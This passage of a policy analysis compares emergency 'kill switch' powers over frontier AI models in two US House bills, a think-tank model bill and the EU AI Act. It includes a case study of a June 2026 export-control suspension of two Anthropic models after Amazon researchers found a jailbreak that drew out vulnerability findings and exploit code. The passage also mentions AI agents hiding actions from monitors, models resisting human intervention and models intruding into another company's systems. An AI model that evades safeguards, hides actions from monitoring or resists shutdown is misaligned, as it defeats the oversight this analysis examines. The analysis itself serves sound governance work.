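The Secretary lifts an order once the developer meets the order's criteria, and must also rescind it, wholly or in part, if doing so would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects a developer against badly chosen criteria. If the order requires Marlow to build a new filter, and the university lab then withdraws its finding, the Secretary has to lift the halt even though Marlow never built the filter.

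A developer can apply at any time to have the order rescinded, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. If Marlow repairs the model by day 12 and applies that day, it should have an answer by day 26. That could be two weeks before the hearing decision, so a developer that accepts the lab's findings will usually do better by repairing the model than by contesting the order.

Applying too early can backfire, however. After denying one application, the Secretary can summarily reject the next unless it rests substantially on new facts. Marlow would probably wait until it had test results showing that the repair works. The bill also sets no automatic consequence for a late answer, so an application could remain undecided after day 14 while the order stayed in force.

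### Emergency procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act has a much shorter procedure. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary can order the company to act, working through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement.

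The bill does not require that the company get notice or a chance to fix the problem before the order. Once ordered to halt, the company must act as soon as practicable, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm to the department that it has complied. The department must then verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. As Anadolu points out, officials would not get direct access to the company's servers, so Marlow's engineers would have to carry out the halt.

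Marlow would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. Marlow could therefore know the outcome within a week, far sooner than it would get a hearing decision under the FRONTIER Act, but it might not receive a reply. The bill does not require the order to include reasons for the halt or conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must explain the determination in a report to Congress, but the report has no deadline.

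The main limit on the order is that the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. If Marlow 4 hid one trivial action from a monitoring program, shutting it down for every customer would fail that test. Cutting off the account involved, or pausing one capability while engineers investigated, would probably pass. Anadolu describes a gradual response in which the government might limit access before ordering a shutdown, but the emergency power does not require officials to try milder steps first. The detailed list of gradual measures, which includes moving users to an earlier version of the model, is among the factors the department must consider when it writes rules on shutdown tools.

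Proportionality covers only part of the formula above. It ties the order to the incident, which is a rough guide to p and H, but the text does not mention the harm the order would do to customers. The department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for individual orders. A court might well read the duty into "proportionate", since an order that closes an emergency room to stop a minor fault is hard to call proportionate.

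The bigger weakness is that a halt order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no end date. If the Secretary stops pursuing a case, the model can return to the market under the FRONTIER Act but stays off it under the AI Kill Switch Act. Proportionality might help if the danger had plainly passed, but Marlow would have to persuade the department or a court to act. A 30-day limit, renewable by a new written determination, would fix this without slowing the first order.

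### Emergency powers in the Center for AI Policy's model bill

The model bill goes much further. According to thezvi, it would let the President declare an emergency over an AI-related national security risk for up to a year, and any longer period would need Congress's approval. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware and impose a general moratorium on frontier AI. A catch-all clause would allow other lawful actions that the new agency's head thought necessary against "an imminent major security risk".

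Neil Chilson, a critic at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason magazine that the bill's emergency powers could last six months. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that they would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Together, the two accounts suggest that the agency could act alone for two months, the President could extend the emergency to a year, and Congress would have to approve anything longer. The Center's *Model Legislation* (2025), an updated version of the bill, keeps emergency powers and bases permits on independent private audits.

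A general moratorium is the largest difference from the House bills. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act must name the developer and the models it covers, and one under the AI Kill Switch Act applies to the company involved in an incident. A moratorium would also stop developers whose models have shown no sign of danger. Halting ten companies for two months, at $20 million a day each, would cost about $12 billion. Against a possible harm of $100 billion, that would raise the threshold for p from about 0.6 percent to about 11 percent. A full year would raise it to about 42 percent.

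An industry-wide moratorium could be justified if, for example, researchers found that every leading model shared a flaw that let anyone remove its safeguards. Halting one company would then only move the attackers to another company's model. But officials who want to stop one company's model shouldn't be able to use a moratorium just because it involves less paperwork.

thezvi, who supports the power in principle, dislikes states of emergency and accepts that a government might manufacture one to gain extra powers. His argument for the power is that a president who believed an AI system was about to cause a disaster would try to stop it anyway, and that it is better to have a law for this. He relies on periodic elections as the democratic check. Elections are a weak check on a two-month order, and if a president invokes the power just after winning one, a year-long emergency could end well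 before voters get a say. A fixed expiry date does more, provided that officials can't simply declare a new emergency on the same facts, and the FRONTIER Act's ban on repeat orders would be worth copying here.

### The critics and the sponsors

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the most developed criticism. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion and far more likely to misuse it.

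An emergency order may come too late to stop a fast-moving incident. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. The department can hardly issue an order about an incident it hasn't heard of, and after learning of one, it must still consult two other officials. An agent that breaks into another company's network may finish within hours. An emergency order would be more useful against a danger that continues for weeks, such as a model that keeps giving weapons help to anyone who asks. Shortening the reporting period to 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce the delay, but the company's own engineers will nearly always be the first people able to act.

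Misuse is the more serious worry. Thierer argues that a government off switch for any information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and he raises First Amendment concerns. A president could, for example, use a safety order to punish a developer whose model gave answers he disliked. Reason compares the AI Kill Switch Act to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers dropped partly because central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The comparison is imperfect, since the Act would leave the shutdown tools with each company. Companies that host their own models can already turn them off, but the Act would let a government official order them to do so.

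The FRONTIER Act would make abuse harder but not impossible. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with some redactions, but need not publish provisional orders. During the first 45 days, when the evidence is thinnest and courts can hear only constitutional claims, the public might learn of an order only from Marlow or from Congress. Publishing a short notice of each provisional order, without dangerous technical details, would place little burden on the government.

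Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to be safer. This is a fair objection to detailed rules on how companies must build shutdown tools. It is weaker against the emergency power, because an order responds to a particular danger, so a company can't satisfy it in advance.

The last criticism is about competition. Thierer points out that American law does not bind Chinese developers, and Reason blames years of approvals and paperwork for the weakness of the US commercial drone industry while China came to dominate the market. That example fits licensing better than emergency orders. Drone companies had to wait for permission to operate, whereas a developer under either House bill can release a model without approval and faces a halt only if something goes wrong. A long or mistaken halt could still drive customers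 to foreign models, perhaps some of them permanently.

Lieu and Moran answer mainly by pointing to the danger of losing control of AI. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu argues that AI systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention, so the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut them down. Moran says AI should keep advancing but people must remain able to control it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, says no current law guarantees that a company can turn off its own model in an emergency. In an August television interview, Lieu called for the bill to pass this year, claiming that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization (Rep. Lieu's office's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

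These replies make a good case for requiring shutdown tools. They don't really answer Thierer's concern about who decides to use them, because a company that can turn off its own model might do so without a government order. The better argument for government halt orders is that some companies will refuse to shut down a model or delay doing so. Marlow bears only part of the harm from a disaster but loses all the revenue from a halt, so it has a reason to wait longer than the public would want.

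A second argument is that the government will act with or without a dedicated law. Roll Call reports that the Commerce Department had already used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer facing any other order on that ground could go to court to block it. This is a real concession to critics who fear improvised orders, and the AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent. But the protection depends on the government's reason for acting, so officials could argue that it did not cover a halt they justified by concerns about foreign access to sensitive technology.

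## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep foreigners from accessing its two newest models. In response, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, and Commerce lifted the order 18 days later. This is the only known case of a US order taking a deployed frontier model off the market. It happened under export law, six weeks before the two House bills were introduced.

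### From launch to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described its safeguards as meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. The US government helped test Fable 5 before the launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, cited a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

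Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. Officials had good reason to take the report seriously, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power, and so had more to lose than to gain by exaggerating.

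The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a harsher account, described in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the company refused because it cared more about its consumer product than about safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention any such request. The company said that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, without details of the security concern, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

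### How an export-control letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a license to export, either to any country or to certain ones. Frontier models were not on the list. The Biden administration had written a rule to add the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts.

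The bureau can still restrict an unlisted item by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company in writing that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The company must comply at once, and there is no draft rule or public comment. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

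The letter to Anthropic was far broader. A Bloomberg report, reprinted by News Times (2026), quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling the company to apply for a license before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide", or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement would last "until further notice".

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One covers items that might end up with military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the interim-controls power before. The military-intelligence provision fits the letter badly, because the ban covered all foreigners, whatever their nationality or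 occupation, and Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

On a Friday evening, Commerce imposed a license requirement on a product Anthropic was already selling. Anthropic had never needed a license and so did not have one. Although Commerce did not technically suspend a license, the effect on the company and its customers was the same as an immediate suspension.

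### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Under the "deemed export" rule in export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so giving a German student in Boston access could have been a breach.

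Business customers made this harder because many of them reach Claude through their own software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) warned that the order could extend to internal tools, automated agents and anything else that passes requests to the models. For example, a sales program that always uses the latest Claude model may have foreign users whom Anthropic never sees.

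Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Willfully violating an order under the Export Control Reform Act is a crime, as the Justice Department explained in an unrelated court filing, and after 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could no longer claim to be unaware of the order. Reddie suggests that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It cut off American customers, although the rule was about foreigners. But to keep serving them, Anthropic would have had to build nationality checks overnight for a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

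Nationality was also a poor proxy for danger. If Anthropic had left the model up for Americans, an American criminal could have kept using the Amazon jailbreak without breaching the letter. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to a model they had helped build, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them may have been the researchers needed to fix it. An order to block the risky cybersecurity requests for everyone would have been narrower and would have addressed the actual problem.

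### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was lawful only if Anthropic exports something when a foreigner types a question and reads the answer. Most legal commentators doubt that it does. The weights stay on servers in the United States, and the user never sees them. Harvard Law Review notes that in 2016 the bureau said "potential access" to technology is not a release of it, and that the bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. The House would have had little reason to pass it if Commerce already had that power.

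Commerce has two better arguments. One is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this, so it can hardly argue that a model's answers transfer nothing valuable. However, the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from the program to the code behind it.

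The other argument is that an individual answer can be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks the export rules arguably cover such answers. This is probably the government's best theory, but it would justify a ban only on answers about cyberattacks, and Lutnick banned everything, including help with poetry and spreadsheets. To defend the full ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate those answers from the rest. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out a broader case for the government, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist for.

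*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, an earlier memo from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that the export rules generally do not apply to software that its maker has published without restrictions. Commerce could therefore use such a letter against a company that keeps its weights private and can monitor its users and cut them off, but generally not against one that has released its weights to everybody. The memo ranked export controls among the more promising existing powers over frontier AI, but concluded that a full licensing regime would need new legislation.

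### What a court could review

The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's work under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part on judicial review. A company therefore cannot bring the usual claim that the agency ignored the evidence or acted arbitrarily. It also does not get the notice and chance to comply that the Administrative Procedure Act usually gives a license holder. It can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the statute allows.

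Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said Fable 5 was integral to its platform and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later, so there was no longer an order to vacate.

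Four House members, two from each party, raised some of the same questions in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The signers included Obernolte and Lieu, who later sponsored the two House bills. The members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export statute requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models could do the same things, when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested answers by June 26, but no public reply is known.

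### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and that Fable 5 had revealed nothing other models couldn't. In its later account, the company said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new model, because nobody knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks.

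Sacks said the same finding enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government has published no technical evidence for this claim, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position.

On the public record, Anthropic has the stronger argument. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had the most to gain from them, and they show only that Amazon's particular examples were harmless, not what the same technique could have drawn out of Fable 5 with more effort. That matters because Anthropic itself describes the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An official who had Amazon's report on Friday morning could not have known how much further the jailbreak went, and perhaps Anthropic could not have known either.

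Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. As far as is known, the center has not published its results. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it seems to weaken the government's case, because the Commerce Secretary acted over the weakness of the original safeguards.

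The order also followed a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. These facts make the missing evidence more damaging, because publishing a finding would have been the easiest way to answer the charge of retaliation. They don't prove that Lutnick acted in bad faith, since the Amazon report was real.

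### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it was the version with fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the list had around 100 organizations. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the worry was anonymous users, because a vetted power company is a known customer. The approved list also resembles the vetted-customer tier in the Romney group's framework.

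But the permission was insecure. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access began to return the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's specific technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

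Anthropic also made four broader commitments to the government:

- early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before release
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- dedicated staff and a "significant" allocation of computing power for joint research
- work with the government and other developers toward a shared but voluntary security standard

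It is unclear how much of this Anthropic had to agree to in order to get the models back. Anthropic presents the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the license requirement after the company agreed to a set of security commitments. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Lutnick said he did so because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. His June 26 letter had also mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not explain it.

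The public knows the text of the June 12 order only because Bloomberg obtained it. The government has not published its technical assessment, if it made one, or the conditions it set for lifting the controls.

### The request to OpenAI

The same month, the administration asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold its next model, GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats this request and the Anthropic order together as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". OpenAI said the government reviews of its model were not sustainable, according to Axios.

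This weakens the theory that the administration only wanted to punish Anthropic. It also shows how little formal power officials may need. President Trump's June 2 executive order on testing advanced models was voluntary and deliberately avoided licensing. A developer may therefore refuse a request to wait, but by the administration's account, Anthropic refused one and then received the export letter. A request also leaves a court nothing to review.

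### Judged as a license suspension

Under an ordinary licensing law, Commerce would have had a recognizable ground for suspending a license, because officials had let the model go ahead and new information then cast doubt on the safeguards they had relied on. But the government gave at least three different reasons for acting. Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, while Sacks emphasized the jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. Each reason implies a different condition for lifting the suspension. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak and could perhaps learn to screen out foreign spies, but it could not speed up the government's work on its own systems.

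Anthropic got little or no notice. Reuters' account suggests the administration first contacted the company that same Friday, which would have left it at most hours to fix the problem. The FRONTIER Act would not necessarily have given it longer. But because the bill ties the end of an order to criteria stated in advance, Anthropic might have had to fix only the jailbreak. Under the export letter, no rule limited what Commerce could ask for in return, and a promise of computing power has no obvious connection to Amazon's finding.

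The bill would also have required different evidence, because Lutnick would have needed to determine that Fable 5 presented an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A few minor vulnerabilities that Haiku 4.5 can also find would fall far short of that standard, but a jailbreak that gave access to the underlying model's full abilities might meet it. The dispute would rightly have been about which of these Amazon had found, and a hearing would have given Anthropic a way to make the government answer that question.

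The improvised order lasted 18 days, while a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have lasted up to 45. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the day of the letter, a decision would not have been due until July 12, nearly two weeks after Commerce lifted the controls. The bill's time limit matters most when talks fail. A provisional order served on June 12 would have lapsed by July 27 unless Lutnick had replaced it with written findings, whereas the export letter could have stayed in force indefinitely.

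Talks succeeded partly because both sides badly wanted a deal. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole US AI industry, which gave the administration a reason to hurry. A smaller developer with a few thousand customers and no allies in the security industry would have had much less bargaining power and might have waited months for the same letter.

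Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants the power to come from a statute, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company under an order has an interest in saying so, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a blocking power days before the letter arrived. He wanted it to be based on outside assessment, with protections against political favoritism.

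Anthropic has also started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. Regulators could use such a scale to decide when a jailbreak justifies a halt, but they would need to do the scoring themselves, because a developer facing a shutdown will tend to understate the severity of jailbreaks in its own models.

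## What an order can stop: deployment, internal use, training and derived models

The June 2026 letter restricted who could access two Claude models, but it did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using them or training a successor. A halt order could go further by closing public access to a model, ending the developer's own use of it, stopping a training run, or barring models derived from the one that raised concern. Officials could check compliance with some of these measures far more easily than with others.

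### Closing public access

If the Secretary of Commerce ordered Marlow to close public access to Marlow 4, its engineers could within hours block new requests. The rest would take longer. Some customers run agents, programs that use the model to carry out long tasks, and cutting one off halfway could, for example, leave a hospital with only half its appointments moved to a new system. Cloud companies that resell Marlow 4 would also have to close their versions.

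Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, an order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. A cloud company selling Marlow 4 under a contract with Marlow would therefore have to stop selling it once it knew about the order. Marlow could not escape the order by selling the model to another firm.

The bill defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, except when access is given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Under an order that stopped only deployment, outside testers could therefore keep working on Marlow 4 and check whether a repair works. Marlow could not keep serving customers just by relabeling them as testers, because their main purpose would have to be testing.

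The Secretary can also limit an order to particular people, purposes or channels of access. If attackers needed thousands of automated requests to get past Marlow 4's safeguards, the order could close the connection that other software uses to reach the model and leave the chat app open.

An order can also allow deployment only with certain safeguards. For example, it could forbid Marlow to offer the model unless a specified filter is running. Marlow could then return to the market as soon as it installed the filter, without waiting up to 14 days for the Secretary to answer an application. But Marlow would have to judge for itself whether the filter met the order's description, and it would violate the order if it judged wrongly.

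### Lesser measures in the AI Kill Switch Act

Anadolu describes the AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown tools as a single set of requirements, but in the U.S. House of Representatives text only some of them are mandatory. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When it writes its rules, the Department of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring the ability to do the following:

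- slow a system down, limit access to it or reduce its computing power
- disable or restrict one capability
- move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version

An emergency order can require any proportionate action, so even if the department's rules never mentioned disabling a single capability, it could order Marlow to do so. But if Marlow had not built the means to do this, the department might have to choose between ordering a full shutdown and doing nothing. The rules should therefore require developers to build tools for milder measures.

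Slowing a model down gives defenders time to respond when an agent is breaking into a network. It does little about dangerous knowledge, since instructions for making a virus are just as dangerous if they arrive slowly. Reducing computing power limits how many copies of the model can work at once, but harmless customers lose service too.

A developer can easily disable a capability that depends on a separate tool. Marlow, for example, can disconnect Marlow 4 from web browsing or from the software that runs the code it writes. Knowledge of biology is much harder to remove because it is spread through the model's weights. Marlow could quickly add a filter that blocks biology questions, but users might find a way around it.

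Falling back to an earlier version keeps customers' software running, as long as that version doesn't have the same flaw. Marlow would have to keep the old model ready, which ties up chips, and its customers' software would have to work with both models. Falling back is feasible for individual requests, since Anthropic's repaired Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to an older model.

### Stopping the company's own use

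To stop internal use, Marlow would close its employees' accounts and switch off any internal software that calls the model. The FRONTIER Act allows this but does not define "internal use". The order would need to include exceptions. Engineers repairing Marlow 4 have to run it thousands of times to test the repair, so Marlow could not lawfully fix the problem if the order stopped all development and internal use. Marlow may also use Marlow 4 to watch its network for intruders, and switching that off could make the company less secure.

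Internal use matters most when a company never sells its best model. Suppose Marlow keeps Marlow 5 to itself and uses a thousand copies of it to write code and run experiments for Marlow 6. A ban on deployment would not stop this work. Yet the copies could break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, or introduce flaws into Marlow 6 that the company's engineers miss.

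The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary halt Marlow 5, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not, because Marlow does not offer the model to anyone else. If Marlow sells a model, an order to stop that model from answering requests could also cover requests from Marlow's own staff.

Orders against internal use are harder to enforce. Customers would notice at once if Marlow put Marlow 4 back on sale during a suspension, but probably only Marlow's employees would know if its engineers kept using Marlow 5. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders does not provide for inspections. The AI Kill Switch Act does, but not for a purely internal model. The FRONTIER Act should provide for inspections, because they would do the most good there.

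If the Secretary wants to keep Marlow 5 out of AI research but let Marlow's accountants use it, the order should bar the model from the computers on which Marlow trains and tests new models. Inspectors could check the connections between systems to enforce this. A ban that covered only requests related to AI research would be difficult to police, because inspectors would have to guess whether a request to speed up some code was for the payroll system or the next training run.

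### Stopping a training run

Training a frontier model can take months, so engineers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, in case the hardware fails. To comply with an order to stop training, Marlow would save a last checkpoint and end the run. When the order ended, it could resume from that checkpoint, having lost time and perhaps some money on idle chips, but little of the training. For this reason, and because no customer depends on an unfinished model, halting training usually costs less than closing a product.

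The checkpoint is a working model, however, and it may already be good at hacking. If the order stopped only the training, Marlow's engineers could still run the checkpoint, so the Secretary should normally restrict internal use as well. Ordering Marlow to delete the checkpoint would be much harsher, and the FRONTIER Act does not provide for that.

It is unclear how early in a training run the Secretary could act. The bill defines a frontier model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. If Marlow plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days at a steady rate, the run would pass the threshold on day 30, and Marlow could argue that no frontier model existed before then. The Secretary could reply that the bill defines a frontier developer to include a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that an unfinished model can count. The Secretary has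 the better argument, but the drafters could settle the question by covering any run planned to exceed the threshold.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no measure aimed at training, so if Marlow 4 were shut down under the bill, Marlow would still be free to train Marlow 5 on the same chips.

### Modified and derived models

The FRONTIER Act automatically extends an order to any model made by changing the suspended model's weights, including by further training, merging it with another model, or shrinking it so that it is cheaper to run. If an order covered only the model it named, Marlow could adjust Marlow 4 slightly, call it Marlow 4.1 and put it back on sale.

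An order also extends to derived models, meaning models developed after the order is served and trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing a request). This includes models made by distillation. The Secretary can exempt models from either rule.

The rule on modified models makes sense, but it is awkward for repairs. If Marlow fixes Marlow 4 by training it further, the repaired model counts as a modified version and stays suspended until the Secretary lifts the order, unless the order already exempts versions with specified safeguards.

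The rule on derived models leaves out small models developed before an order. Suppose that a month before the order, Marlow trained a small model called Marlow Mini on Marlow 4's answers, using 10^24 operations. The automatic extension does not cover Mini because Marlow developed it before the order. The Secretary can name additional models in an order, but only frontier models, and Mini used a hundredth of the computing power needed to qualify as one. If Mini had learned from Marlow 4 how to make the virus, the Secretary would probably have no way to halt it. Removing the date limit would close this gap.

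The bill also does not define "in substantial part". If Marlow 4 wrote 60 percent of Marlow 6's training data, Marlow 6 is clearly a derived model, while 2 percent is probably too little. Marlow 6 is harder to classify if Marlow 4 graded millions of its practice answers and Marlow trained it on the grades, because it then learned from Marlow 4's outputs without seeing a sentence that Marlow 4 wrote. If Marlow 4 only wrote the software that ran the training, Marlow 6 would not be a derived model, even though Marlow 4 had a large part in making it.

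The rule can also cover models that pose no danger. A tiny model that sorts customer emails could fall under the order because Marlow trained it on Marlow 4's answers. Making Marlow ask for an exemption is reasonable during the first 45 days, when nobody knows what dangerous abilities a derived model has picked up. That requirement becomes harder to justify with each renewal, and the Secretary should exempt groups of plainly harmless models early.

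### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a broader power over public access. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, or to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger to the EU as a whole. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers what customers already have. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

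Article 93's condition about serious concern applies to measures that reduce risk, but a recall request need only be "necessary and appropriate". A recital (an explanatory passage before the law's articles), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, presents recall as one way of enforcing providers' duties in general. The text would therefore let the Commission ask a company to withdraw a model over missing paperwork, though such a request would probably fail as disproportionate. The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher threshold and limits how long each order lasts, whereas Article 93 has no time limit.

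Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter under Article 93(3). A similar procedure would have been useful in June, when it was unclear which of Anthropic's promises to the US government were conditions for getting its models back.

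The power to restrict supply applies only to the EU market. It covers commercial supply for distribution or use there, whether paid or free, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. Under a restriction, Marlow could therefore still use the model internally, train a successor and sell the model in the United States. The Commission might try to limit internal use or training by requesting measures to reduce risk, but it is unclear from the article whether it could.

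| Target | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Yes, wholly or in part | Yes, after a covered incident | Yes, within the EU |
| Company's own use | Yes | Only for models it also offers to others | Unclear |
| Training | Yes, but possibly not before 10^26 operations | No | Unclear |
| Modified and derived models | Automatic, with gaps | No specific rule | No specific rule |

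The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2026, but no use of Article 93 was publicly known as of early December. The AI Office began by sending requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

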